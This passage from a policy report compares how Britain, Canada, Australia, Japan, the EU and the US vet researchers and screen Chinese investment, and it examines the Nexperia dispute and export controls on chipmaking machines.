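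Nobody outside government can tell how many of those people were Chinese. The Foreign Office does not publish ATAS decisions by nationality because the scheme is "country-agnostic", according to a ministerial answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament.

Delay is the most common complaint. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP whose constituency includes the University of St Andrews, says that some scholars have waited up to six months against a target of 28 days, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers*. Responding to a similar complaint, the minister Chris Elmore said that officials had processed 98% of the past year's applications within 30 working days, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025). They can both be right, because with about 30,000 decisions a year, the other 2% is about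 600 people, many of whom may have a job offer or a grant with a fixed starting date.

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) does not cover a British professor who works with a laboratory in China without hosting foreign students or researchers. The government set up the Research Collaboration Advice Team in 2021 to advise universities on such proposed partnerships, but the team cannot forbid them. Export controls can also apply, but only to listed technology, and investment screening can apply only to certain deals.

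The Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank, argued that the vetting was too lenient. Using public sources, it found hundreds of people at British universities who were researching seven of the most sensitive ATAS subjects and had ties to military-linked Chinese universities. Those ties would have barred them from almost all postgraduate study in the United States. The society did not accuse them of any wrongdoing. Its finding shows how far British and American rules differ, but is little evidence of which country's rules are right.

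*Tighter research security has ‘chilling effect’ on collaboration* (2026), in Times Higher Education, covered a September 2026 report that found British academics were critical of the tighter measures and said the measures had a chilling effect on collaboration. The government was then preparing a new strategy. *UK response to research security threats ‘lacks agility and speed’* (2026), also in Times Higher Education, reported that in early November MPs criticized the government's response to research threats as lacking agility and speed. The MPs argued that a better resourced system would let universities build lucrative links with China safely.

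### Canada checks projects and affiliations

Canada attaches its conditions to research grants. It began in July 2021 with guidelines for projects with a partner outside the university, and tested them on one programme that pairs academics with companies. In the first year, officials sent 48 of 1,158 applications (about 4%) to the national security agencies for advice and refused to fund 32 of those 48, according to the Government of Canada.

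A stricter policy followed on 1 May 2024. If a university applies for a federal grant to advance a sensitive technology, nobody working on the funded research may be affiliated with, or receive money or in-kind support from, an institution connected to a foreign military or security service that could endanger Canada. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern* requires applicants to attest that they comply.

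The Canadian government publishes the two lists that applicants need. One has 11 categories of technology and now serves the older guidelines too, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Federal Policies*. The categories include AI and quantum technology, and microelectronics comes under digital infrastructure. The other list names research organisations in China, Iran and Russia, according to Academica's *Canada releases list of foreign organizations banned from federally-funded research partnerships*. Its first version had about 100 names, most of them Chinese.

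The wording excludes a good deal of research. A computer scientist who designs a new kind of AI model needs an attestation, but a biologist who uses an existing model to sort images does not, because that work does not advance AI. The rule also covers only current affiliations, so someone who has left a listed university can join a funded team. It does not apply to work that a company or a foreign scholarship pays for.

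It is hard to say whether the policy has stopped much. When it was new, the Government of Canada's *Annual Report on the Implementation of Research Security Policies* deferred any results to the 2024–25 report, because the rule first needed a full year in operation. A count of refusals would miss the policy's main effect, because researchers can read the list beforehand, and most of those with a listed affiliation will presumably drop it or not apply.

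### Australia and Japan use export law

Before Australia amended its defence trade law in 2024, sending controlled technology abroad required a permit, but explaining it to a foreign colleague in Melbourne generally did not. The amended law makes it an offence to disclose the technology in this way without a permit, much like the American "deemed export" rule. It also covers some onward transfers between foreign countries and some services related to military goods. The government began enforcing the new offences, which carry prison terms of up to ten years, in March 2025.

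Australia tightened its law in exchange for being able to trade most defence technology with the United States and Britain without licences under AUKUS, the three countries' security pact. The new domestic rule also exempts disclosures to citizens of about two dozen other friendly countries. Universities feared that ordinary teaching would need permits and won an exemption for fundamental research, meaning basic or applied work intended for publication. Most academic AI research falls under this exemption, so the law matters more to laboratories that design controlled chips or work on defence contracts.

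Before May 2022, Japanese universities needed no licence to share controlled technology with residents, and export law treated foreigners as residents after six months in the country or as soon as they took a job there. Universities now need a licence to share it with residents under strong foreign influence. This category covers people who work for a foreign government or organisation, receive a large share of their income from a foreign government, or act on its instructions. It can include a doctoral student on a Chinese state scholarship or a Japanese professor with a second salary from a Chinese state university.

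Japan's test is based on a person's obligations rather than their nationality. This makes it fairer than a nationality rule but harder to apply, because a university has to ask its staff about their other income and largely trust their answers. Like the Australian rule, the test applies only to technology on the control list, which leaves out most published work on machine learning.

### The European Union advises and member states decide

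EU governments adopted a joint recommendation on research security in May 2024. They agreed that each member state should set up an advice service, funding bodies should assess risks before they award grants, and universities should check their partners. AI, advanced chips and quantum technology are among the fields the EU considers most sensitive. The recommendation is not binding, so a university that does very little breaks no EU law. The governments also insisted on academic freedom and non-discrimination, and the text does not name China.

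The European Commission has more control over research that it funds itself. Under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, it can limit participation in sensitive projects to organisations in member states and chosen partner countries. Since the 2023–24 work programme, it has also excluded organisations based in China from "innovation actions", the projects closest to a finished product. These limits do not apply to research funded by national governments, companies or Chinese scholarships.

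The Netherlands has proposed to go further. In April 2025 its government published a draft law to screen people before they gain access to sensitive knowledge at a university or research institute, and estimated that this would require about 8,000 checks a year. The screening would cover every nationality, including the Dutch, and start in 2027 at the earliest. Dutch universities accepted the aim but doubted that the government could process so many people without driving good candidates away.

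Germany, first on CSET's research list, leaves most decisions to its universities. In June 2023, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg stopped admitting doctoral students funded only by the China Scholarship Council, because recipients must pledge loyalty to the Chinese state. Other German universities still accepted these students, so they could use the scholarship there instead.

### The United States moves towards a ban

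Washington has moved from managing risks to forbidding contact. The rules in force by 2025, tracked by COGR, an association of American research universities, required scientists to disclose their foreign ties, certify that they belonged to no "malign" foreign talent programme, and take security training. Institutions with more than $50 million a year in federal research money needed a research security programme. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 had separately barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support China's military.

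On 8 July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which provides about a quarter of federal support for basic research at universities, announced a stricter policy. Its *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* states that measures to reduce the risk of working with organisations on American restricted lists are "not sufficient". NSF therefore planned to ban the use of its money for such collaborations in fiscal year 2027, which began in October. Senior researchers on a grant would also have to give up any position at, or research funding from, a listed organisation while the grant lasts.

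The lists include hundreds of leading Chinese universities and laboratories. The magazine *Science*, quoted in SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, described the policy as a ban on working with nearly all Chinese research institutions. The letter itself bans only joint work on NSF-funded research, and would still allow an American scientist to write a paper with a listed university on a project that NSF does not support. But it does not define "collaboration", and universities asked whether a conference conversation or a shared byline would count, according to Guancha's *美国科研新规损人不利己，几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report in *Science*.

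The Defense Department expanded its research blacklist to include some of China's most prominent universities, according to China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026). Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* that by October the department had ordered 30 American universities to review their ties with foreign institutions or risk losing federal funding, and that some cut ties to comply.

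A rule proposed by the White House budget office would reach furthest, because it would apply to federal grants generally. Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed rule would fundamentally impact federal grant and financial assistance framework* (2026) quotes the text, which would forbid recipients to spend grant money on any "bilateral or multilateral collaboration" involving certain foreign countries or organisations, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Guancha gives the example of Omar Yaghi, who won the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later moved from Berkeley to Tsinghua University in Beijing. In July Tsinghua was not on the lists that NSF uses, but the budget office's rule would stop scientists from using federal grants to work with him.

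The word "multilateral" matters to allies because if a German and a Chinese laboratory are both members of a project, an American team might have to leave it or ask for the Chinese member's removal. *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (Song, 2026) reports that physicists who depend on large international experiments raised a similar objection, and that the public sent in nearly 500,000 comments on the whole rule. *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026) still described the rule as a proposal in early December. In May, Representative John Moolenaar introduced a narrower ban, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which went to a House committee.

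### Do the lists agree?

The Group of Seven (G7) has tried to bring these systems closer together. In June 2022 its working group on research security and integrity published common values and principles. Members agreed to protect academic freedom, to keep research as open as possible and as secure as necessary, and to share responsibility among governments, funders, universities and researchers. The G7 later added a collection of good practices and an online academy. The principles are voluntary and do not list technologies, institutions or people. Australia and the Netherlands are not G7 members, although the EU takes part.

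| | What prompts a check | Who decides | Does the rule name Chinese institutions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | A foreigner from a non-exempt country wants to work in a listed subject | The Foreign Office, person by person | No |
| Canada | A federal grant would advance a listed technology | Applicants attest and funders check | Yes |
| Australia | Someone discloses controlled technology to a foreigner | The Defence Department, by permit | No |
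| Japan | Someone discloses controlled technology to a person under strong foreign influence | The trade ministry, by licence | Only on a list for weapons risks |
| EU | A project applies for EU research money | The Commission | It can exclude all organisations in China |
| United States (NSF plan) | A project applies for NSF money | Applicants certify and NSF sets the ban | Yes, hundreds |

The governments largely agree on which fields are sensitive. Nearly every system covers AI, quantum technology and advanced chips in some form. But the governments disagree about which people and institutions are too risky, so what happens to an applicant depends on where they apply.

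A hypothetical Chinese engineer has a master's degree from a military university, which she has since left, and wants to do a doctorate on machine learning for drones. The 2020 proclamation would keep her out of the United States. Britain would examine her and her project and might refuse her. In Canada, she could join a federally funded team because her affiliation has ended, provided immigration officials admitted her. Japan would require a license only for the controlled technology she sees, and only if she still had an obligation to the Chinese state. In most of the EU, visa officers and the university would make most of the decision. If Britain refused her, the G7 principles would not require it to tell the others.

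The systems differ just as much for people who are not Chinese. A German citizen with a part-time post at the same military university needs no ATAS certificate in Britain, because EU citizens are exempt. Canada would bar him from grants for sensitive research, and Japan would require a licence before anyone showed him controlled technology.

### What the rules cost, and the China Initiative

Universities have financial interests at stake as well as principles. About 154,000 students from China were at British universities in 2022–23, around a fifth of all foreign students, and they pay much higher fees than British students. Australian universities also depend on fees from Chinese students. Most of these students take taught courses that no screening scheme covers, so the direct loss from a few thousand refusals would be small. Vice-chancellors worry more that applicants will see a country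 as hostile, or that the Chinese government will discourage them from going there.

AI laboratories also need researchers educated in China. The think tank MacroPolo examined papers from a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that, of the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A rule that drives Chinese-educated researchers away can itself transfer technology, because many would take their knowledge to China.

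The main evidence on that danger comes from the "China Initiative", which the US Justice Department launched in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft. Prosecutors increasingly charged academics with hiding Chinese positions or grants. *MIT Technology Review* traced 77 cases in 2021 and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge of economic espionage or trade secret theft, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT four months later.

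A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of tax offences and of lying about his ties to China. In 2025 he took a post at Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen, so the prosecution did not keep his expertise out of China.

The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, said he had found no bias in the decisions to prosecute. But he said that the initiative's name, and grouping cases under it, had fed a harmful perception that the department treated people of Chinese descent as suspects.

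In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues measured some of the damage from the prosecutions by surveying 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between late 2021 and early 2022. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. An advocacy group circulated the survey, so the most worried scientists may have been more likely to respond. But the team also tracked the addresses scientists listed on their papers and found that departures from the United States rose faster after 2018. Better pay and laboratories in China, the pandemic and anti-Asian violence also gave scientists reasons to leave, so the study cannot establish how many left because of the prosecutions.

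Discrimination remains a concern under the newer rules. In *Research Security* (January 2026), the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, advised federal agencies to assess their safeguards against discrimination. Congress has already required the Pentagon to notify researchers it suspects of knowingly working with a blacklisted organisation and to let them appeal, according to the AAU, which represents leading American research universities.

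Critics of the 2026 rules also object on legal grounds. Export law exempts fundamental research only if nobody restricts who may take part or what they may publish. The campaign group Stand Up for Science argues that a federal ban on foreign collaborators would disqualify funded research from that exemption, according to the American Institute of Physics. If that is correct, a rule meant to protect research would put much ordinary laboratory work under export licensing, including exchanges with British or Japanese colleagues. Hu makes a related point from the Chinese side, arguing that the Entity List was written to control exports and does not forbid joint papers, so NSF is using it for a purpose it was not designed to serve. Hu describes the list accurately, but a funder may still attach its own conditions to its grants.

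### The security services' reply

Intelligence officials argue that open laboratories give China's military help that it could not easily buy. In January 2020, American prosecutors charged a lieutenant in the People's Liberation Army who had allegedly concealed her rank while studying at Boston University. In October 2023, the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand security services appeared together in California to warn technology companies and universities about Chinese theft. In April 2024, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, briefed the leaders of 24 British universities.

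Another argument for vetting is that it works. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said in July 2022 that more than 50 students linked to China's People's Liberation Army had left Britain after the government tightened the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). This is one of the few public figures for what any of these schemes has achieved, but it does not show what the students were working on or whether they continued in another country.

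Both parties in Washington share the concern. At a hearing of the House committee on China, Ro Khanna, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that American research "cannot be weaponized by the People’s Liberation Army" and named quantum technology and sensitive AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*. Few critics dispute that aim. According to Guancha, Peter Michelson, a Stanford physicist who organised hundreds of colleagues against an earlier Moolenaar bill, objects that a general ban also ends work that benefits the United States.

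The two sides would be easier to reconcile if governments published more. Much of the evidence for a threat is secret, while the people burdened by controls can describe the effects in public. Imbrie and Fedasiuk proposed in 2020 that the United States and its partners collect data on transfers together, release what they safely can and standardise their visa checks. Six years later, each government still counts different things. Britain counts people and Canada publishes the number of project applications, but neither figure shows whether the knowledge stayed out of Chinese military laboratories.

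### Which partners matter most

Britain matters most for AI research. It is China's second-largest partner in AI papers after the United States, and by Joske's count it received as many PLA scientists as the United States did. It also already has a working system for vetting individuals. Canada and Australia come next, with strong AI groups and many Chinese doctoral students. In the EU, Germany and the Netherlands have the most to protect and still rely heavily on their universities' judgement. Japan trains fewer Chinese AI researchers, and its cooperation matters more for chip and materials laboratories.

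Singapore is the obvious gap, as it belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU and is not on CSET's research list. It hosted more than 100 PLA scientists and more of the award winners than Britain did.

Even full agreement among these countries would protect some fields much better than others. Imbrie and Fedasiuk observed in 2020 that machine learning algorithms had already spread widely, while chip fabrication and quantum computing were harder to enter. AI researchers publish most of their methods, so a Chinese group can read about them without an American or British co-author. Chip process engineering depends more on skills that people learn by working beside someone who has them. A common rule for the few hundred laboratories that teach such skills would burden the partners less than a ban on most Chinese universities, and it would leave a refused applicant with fewer places to go.

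## Investment screening: Chinese purchases of European technology firms

Buying a company can transfer more knowledge than a doctoral student can take home, because the buyer can decide where all the company's knowledge goes. The owner elects the directors, who can license patents to the parent company, send engineers to train its staff, ship machines to its plants and choose where to develop the next product. Much of this needs no export licence, because control lists cover only some technologies. Even a minority investor can get access to technical plans if the stake comes with a board seat.

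Imbrie and Fedasiuk counted $56.8 billion of Chinese technology investment from 2014 to 2019. About $18.6 billion of it went to Britain (11.8%), the Netherlands (10.9%) and Germany (10.0%), the leading destinations after the United States. The share invested outside the United States is 62% in their chart but 65% in their text. The data cover only large deals, so they miss most stakes in start-ups.

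Total Chinese investment in the EU and Britain peaked in 2016, fell to €6.8 billion in 2023 and recovered to €10 billion in 2024, according to the research firm Rhodium Group and MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Only €4.1 billion of the 2024 total paid for acquisitions. The rest went into new plants, and Hungary, where Chinese companies are building battery and electric car factories, received more than any other country. In those industries the Chinese investor often has the better technology. The firms that Chinese owners bought years ago may now be a bigger source of European know-how than new takeovers.

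### How a screening body decides

A review usually starts when the buyer files a notice describing its owners and the target company. Officials then ask what know-how the target has, who depends on its products and what the buyer's government could make it do. They can clear the deal, block it or attach conditions. Conditions might keep patents and machines in the country, bar the new owner's staff from certain files or put a government-approved director on the board.

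| | United States | Britain | EU minimum from January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A committee of government departments, CFIUS; only the president can block a deal | A cabinet minister | Each member state |
| Which deals need notice | Mainly stakes in firms whose technology would need an export licence to reach the buyer, and some purchases by foreign states | Stakes above 25% in listed sectors, including AI | Investments in listed sectors, including AI |
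| What counts as control | Power over important decisions, with no fixed percentage | More than 25% of shares or votes, or less if it brings "material influence" | Influence over management; purely financial stakes are exempt |
| How late officials can review a deal nobody notified | No limit | Generally five years | At least 15 months and up to five years, depending on the country |

American officials can also review some non-controlling stakes if the investor gets a board seat or access to unpublished technical information. Japan has one of the lowest thresholds. Since 2020, foreigners have had to give notice before buying 1% of a listed company in a sensitive industry, although many purely financial investors are exempt.

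### Britain orders a sale at Newport

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes transistors, diodes and other simple chips. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group, bought it in 2019. In 2021, Nexperia raised its stake in Newport Wafer Fab, a chip plant in south Wales, from 14% to 100%. Britain's National Security and Investment Act took effect in January 2022, but it let ministers review deals made since November 2020, including this one.

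In November 2022 the business secretary ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the plant. The government feared that Nexperia would gain access to the expertise of neighbouring firms and restart work on compound semiconductors, which can handle higher power and frequencies than silicon. It was less concerned about the simple chips made there. Nexperia replied that it had rescued a struggling company and its jobs. A year later Vishay, an American chipmaker, agreed to buy the plant for $177 million.

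The Newport order was one of several disputes over Nexperia's Chinese ownership. Van Gerven (2025) reports in *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* that these disputes led the company's managers to ask the Dutch government in late 2023 to help it gain recognition as a Dutch company. The managers proposed an independent supervisory board, a Western shareholder and eventually a stock market listing. Zhang Xuezheng, who ran Nexperia and controlled Wingtech, called the plans "unacceptable". The Netherlands had no power like Britain's to reopen the original sale, because its general screening law, in force since 2023, covered only deals made since September 2020.

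### The American rule and the Dutch order

The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. The restrictions did not apply to Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia until 29 September 2025, when the Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule. The rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms, to stop those firms from buying American technology through subsidiaries.

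At a meeting on 12 June, American officials warned the Dutch that to avoid the restrictions, "it is almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced", according to minutes quoted in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025).

On 30 September, one day after the American rule appeared, the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. His order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Separately, some of Nexperia's managers went to the Enterprise Chamber, a court in Amsterdam that handles company disputes. In early October the court suspended Zhang and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under a temporary administrator.

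According to the court papers, Zhang told Nexperia to buy $200 million of silicon wafers from another of his companies, about three times what it needed. Bloomberg's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025), citing people close to the dispute, reports that he also planned to ship machines out of plants in Germany and Britain and transfer patents to China. If those anonymous accounts are right, the case is a clear example of an owner using ordinary company powers to move technology.

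Karremans told MPs that no other country had pressured him, but the June minutes and the one-day gap make it hard to believe that the American rule played no part. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) acknowledges that the government was seeking an exemption for Nexperia. But the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had its own reasons to act, and its *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* states that the minister's order played no role in its decision.

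The rule may even have encouraged the transfer it was meant to prevent. Before September 2025, Wingtech had a reason to keep Nexperia European and independent, because an independent Nexperia could still buy American technology. *The Nexperia crisis* (2025), from the Brussels economic research institute Bruegel, argues that the rule removed that benefit and so prompted Zhang to move production to China. The rule cannot explain everything he did, since his quarrel with his European managers went back to 2023.

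### China stops the chips

On 4 October, China's commerce ministry halted exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Europe, but more than 70% of its chips went through China for assembly, testing or packaging. Bruegel puts Nexperia's share of the European car industry's needs at 40%. The chips cost little, but carmakers could not quickly replace them, because substitutes for parts that control airbags or lights have to pass reliability tests.

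Volkswagen and Volvo warned that factories might close, and Honda halted a plant in Mexico. Germany's car industry association said that production could soon stop, according to Evertiq's *VDA warns of potential automotive production disruptions amid Nexperia crisis* (2025). Relief came mainly through talks between the United States and China. After Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and on 9 November China lifted its export ban. Karremans suspended his own order on 19 November, calling China's steps a "show of goodwill". European carmakers still needed until January 2026 to work around the shortage, according to Tan's *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (2026).

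### Who owns and supplies Nexperia now

Wingtech still owns Nexperia through a subsidiary, but the court-appointed administrator holds most of the votes. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. By then the company had split. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that the Dutch headquarters lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025. Revenue hardly changed, at $2.04 billion.

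Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese sides are each replacing what the other supplied. The Dutch side stopped sending wafers to China and is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. The Chinese side has found other wafers and restarted the Dongguan plant, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Wingtech has also suffered, losing 406 million yuan (about $60 million) in the first half of 2026, and has raised the possibility of an investment treaty claim, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026).

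Dutch and Chinese courts are issuing conflicting orders. A Chinese court froze up to 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese court freezes $381m of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026). *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and others, alleging that they built a rival supply chain. On 11 November 2026, the Enterprise Chamber told Wingtech to withdraw two claims in China and let the court-appointed officials look for investors, or face fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no force in China.

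Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports Wingtech's claim that the officials prefer to let it keep the Chinese companies while outside investors take control of the rest. Wingtech calls this "expropriation" driven by discrimination against Chinese investors. The officials deny that they are preparing a majority sale or seeking to divide the company. A minority stake for Wingtech would help Nexperia because it could take the company below the American rule's 50% threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends that rule only until 10 January 2027.

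### The cost of not telling partners

Telecom Live's *Dutch minister defends Nexperia takeover amid chip supply strains* (2025) reports that Karremans said the intervention had worked and that he had deliberately not told European allies or the American and Chinese governments before he acted. A leak could have given Zhang time to move patents or money. But secrecy also meant that the German government had no chance to ask carmakers to build up stocks or test other suppliers, although Germany has Nexperia's largest factory and Europe's largest car industry. Dutch News' *Dutch MPs show more understanding for Nexperia intervention* (2025) reports that Karremans later conceded he "could certainly have handled things differently".

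Tan places more of the blame on Washington. He says American officials gave the Dutch advance notice but presented the rule "more as a ransom note" than as an attempt to coordinate. He proposes that allies agree beforehand to answer a Chinese export stop with joint controls on goods that China needs. Such a threat might have deterred Beijing, but governments whose factories were about to run out of chips might have been reluctant to carry it out. Consultation could have given governments time to prepare for the dependence on Dongguan, but it would not have removed it.

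In 2016 a Chinese fund bid for Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment. Germany cleared the deal but then withdrew its approval. According to German press reports, it did so after a warning from American intelligence. President Obama blocked the sale of Aixtron's American business that December, and the bid collapsed. The two governments had a much easier task than the Dutch because they acted before the buyer had taken control.

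The Nexperia case is mainly evidence of what a U.S. partner risks when it intervenes in a company whose products are partly made in China. It provides little evidence of how much advanced technology China gains through takeovers, because Nexperia's chips are decades behind AI processors.

### Europe's new rules and America's favoured investors

Since 2020, EU member states have exchanged information about foreign investments under a common framework, which also lets the Commission give a non-binding opinion. A revised regulation will replace it on 17 January 2028. Every member state will then have to screen investments in a minimum set of fields, including AI, dual-use goods and critical raw materials, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments*. The new rules will also cover foreign investors that buy through a subsidiary inside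 the EU.

The first phase of a review can last at most 45 days. Jones Day notes in *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026) that there will be no central authority or single filing, and it expects national differences to persist. A buyer refused in Germany could therefore still get approval to buy a similar company in another member state. Bruegel wants a central European body with binding powers, but member states have kept the final decision.

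The regulation would also do little about a case like Nexperia's once the sale is complete. It generally exempts reorganisations within a corporate group, according to Paperjam's *Foreign investment screening*, and moving patents between subsidiaries is not a new investment. Bruegel proposes that European governments also review technology that foreign-owned companies send abroad.

The United States eases its investment screening for a few partners that screen well themselves. It lists Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand as "excepted foreign states". Qualifying investors from these countries need not notify American officials of certain deals in advance, and officials do not review their non-controlling stakes, though they can still review takeovers. To stay on the list, a country needs a robust screening system and must coordinate with Washington. Of the six countries that Imbrie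 and colleagues ranked highest for investment screening, only Britain is on the list. It omits Germany, the Netherlands, France, Italy and Japan, although Chinese buyers have invested far more in Dutch technology than in New Zealand's.

### Money going out to China

Investment in Chinese companies can also transfer know-how to China. An American venture fund that backs a Chinese AI company may help it recruit engineers, find customers and avoid mistakes that other start-ups have made. The US Treasury's rule on such investments bans some stakes in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies and requires investors to report others. For AI, the ban depends on a model's purpose and how much computing was used to train it, but it covers military uses whatever the model's size. Congress put the programme into law in December 2025 and extended it to supercomputing and hypersonic weapons, leaving the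 Treasury to write the detailed rules.

Few partners have anything similar. In January 2025 the European Commission asked member states to review their companies' investments in the same three fields, going back to 2021, but it did not ask them to ban any. A Chinese start-up that loses an American investor can therefore look for one in Paris or London. China also has plenty of its own capital, and money is easier to replace than a lithography machine, so the rule's value depends largely on the expertise investors bring.

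### Does screening drive away useful capital?

Critics argue that screening raises the cost of capital for the companies a country wants to keep. A start-up with fewer possible buyers may sell for less, and an investor facing months of uncertainty may put its money elsewhere. Official figures may understate the effect because they leave out deals that investors abandoned before filing. Of the deals they formally screened in 2023, EU governments blocked only about 1% and attached conditions to about 10%.

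Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, says in the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026) that the revised rules preserve Europe's openness and help keep it "a safe and attractive place to do business". The Newport case offers some support, because an American company bought the plant after Britain forced its Chinese-owned buyer to sell. But the sale took more than a year, and a less attractive plant might have closed.

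Allowing a purchase on conditions costs less than blocking it, but the government then has to enforce those conditions for as long as the buyer owns the firm. According to Bruegel, Wingtech promised in 2019 that Nexperia's headquarters, operations and independence would remain in Europe. When Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and Wingtech's founder, began to undo that arrangement, the Dutch government had no ordinary way to enforce the promise.

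## Chipmaking machines: the agreement with the Netherlands and Japan

The Dutch government has more control over ASML than it had over Nexperia, because ASML needs an export licence to ship its best machines to China. Such machines are the strongest chokepoint that American allies hold. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to join the United States in restricting them, and China's chip output since then is some of the best evidence of what joint controls can do.

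### Who makes which machine

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Dozens of kinds of machine work on the wafer in hundreds of steps, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy. The factory repeats a cycle of steps for each layer of the chip, so it cannot finish a chip if it lacks any one kind of machine.

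| Step | What the machine does | American makers | Dutch makers | Japanese makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Adds a thin film of material | Applied Materials, Lam Research | ASM International | Tokyo Electron, Kokusai |
| Coating and developing | Spreads photoresist, then washes part of it away after exposure | None of note | None of note | Tokyo Electron, Screen |
| Lithography | Projects the circuit pattern onto the photoresist | None of note | ASML | Nikon, Canon |
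| Etching | Removes the film where no photoresist protects it | Lam Research, Applied Materials | None of note | Tokyo Electron |
| Measurement | Checks the pattern and finds defects | KLA, Applied Materials | ASML, in a few products | Lasertec, Tokyo Electron |

Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron supply 80–85% of the world's chipmaking equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee puts ASML's share of lithography at about 83%. ASML was the largest of the five in 2025, with revenue of $27.5 billion, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. Tokyo Electron has 91% of the market for coating and developing machines, according to an unsigned online guide, *The Machine Behind AI*.

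Washington needed different things from the Netherlands and Japan. No American company competes with ASML in lithography, so the Netherlands could withhold machines that the United States could not. Tokyo Electron competes with American companies in etching and deposition, so Japan's main contribution would be to stop its firms from taking the sales that American firms gave up. Germany also has a part, though a less visible one, because the German company Carl Zeiss SMT is the only supplier of ASML's lenses and mirrors.

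### How older machines print advanced chips

The width of the narrowest lines that a lithography machine can print close together in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

narrowest line = *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor *k* depends on how well the factory runs the process, and it cannot physically fall below 0.25. EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and a typical aperture of 0.33, so their limit is about 10 nanometres.

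The more advanced DUV machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of them, called immersion machines, put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. Their resolution limit is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres.

The name "7-nanometre" only labels a generation of chips. These chips have no parts that small, but their densest lines are about 20 nanometres wide or less. An immersion machine can still make them through multiple patterning, which means printing a layer in several passes so that the lines from one pass fall between those from another. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC mass-produced 7-nanometre chips this way by 2018.

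Each extra pass takes machine time and must line up almost perfectly with the one before. Misaligned passes lower the yield, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* cites industry sources who in 2023 put the 7-nanometre yield of SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, at about 50%. TSMC had reached 76% in 2017, before it used EUV. Using CSIS's figures of $10,000 and 550 phone chips per wafer, each working chip costs $24 at TSMC's yield and $36 at SMIC's.

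Defects reduce yields more for AI chips than for phone chips, because AI chips are much larger. If defects fall at random, a chip with four times the area of a phone chip works only if all four phone-sized areas are free of defects. TSMC's yield would therefore fall from 76% to 33% (0.76⁴), and SMIC's from 50% to 6% (0.5⁴). Real yields are higher than this simple model predicts, because designers add spare circuits and disable the faulty ones.

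### The agreement, step by step

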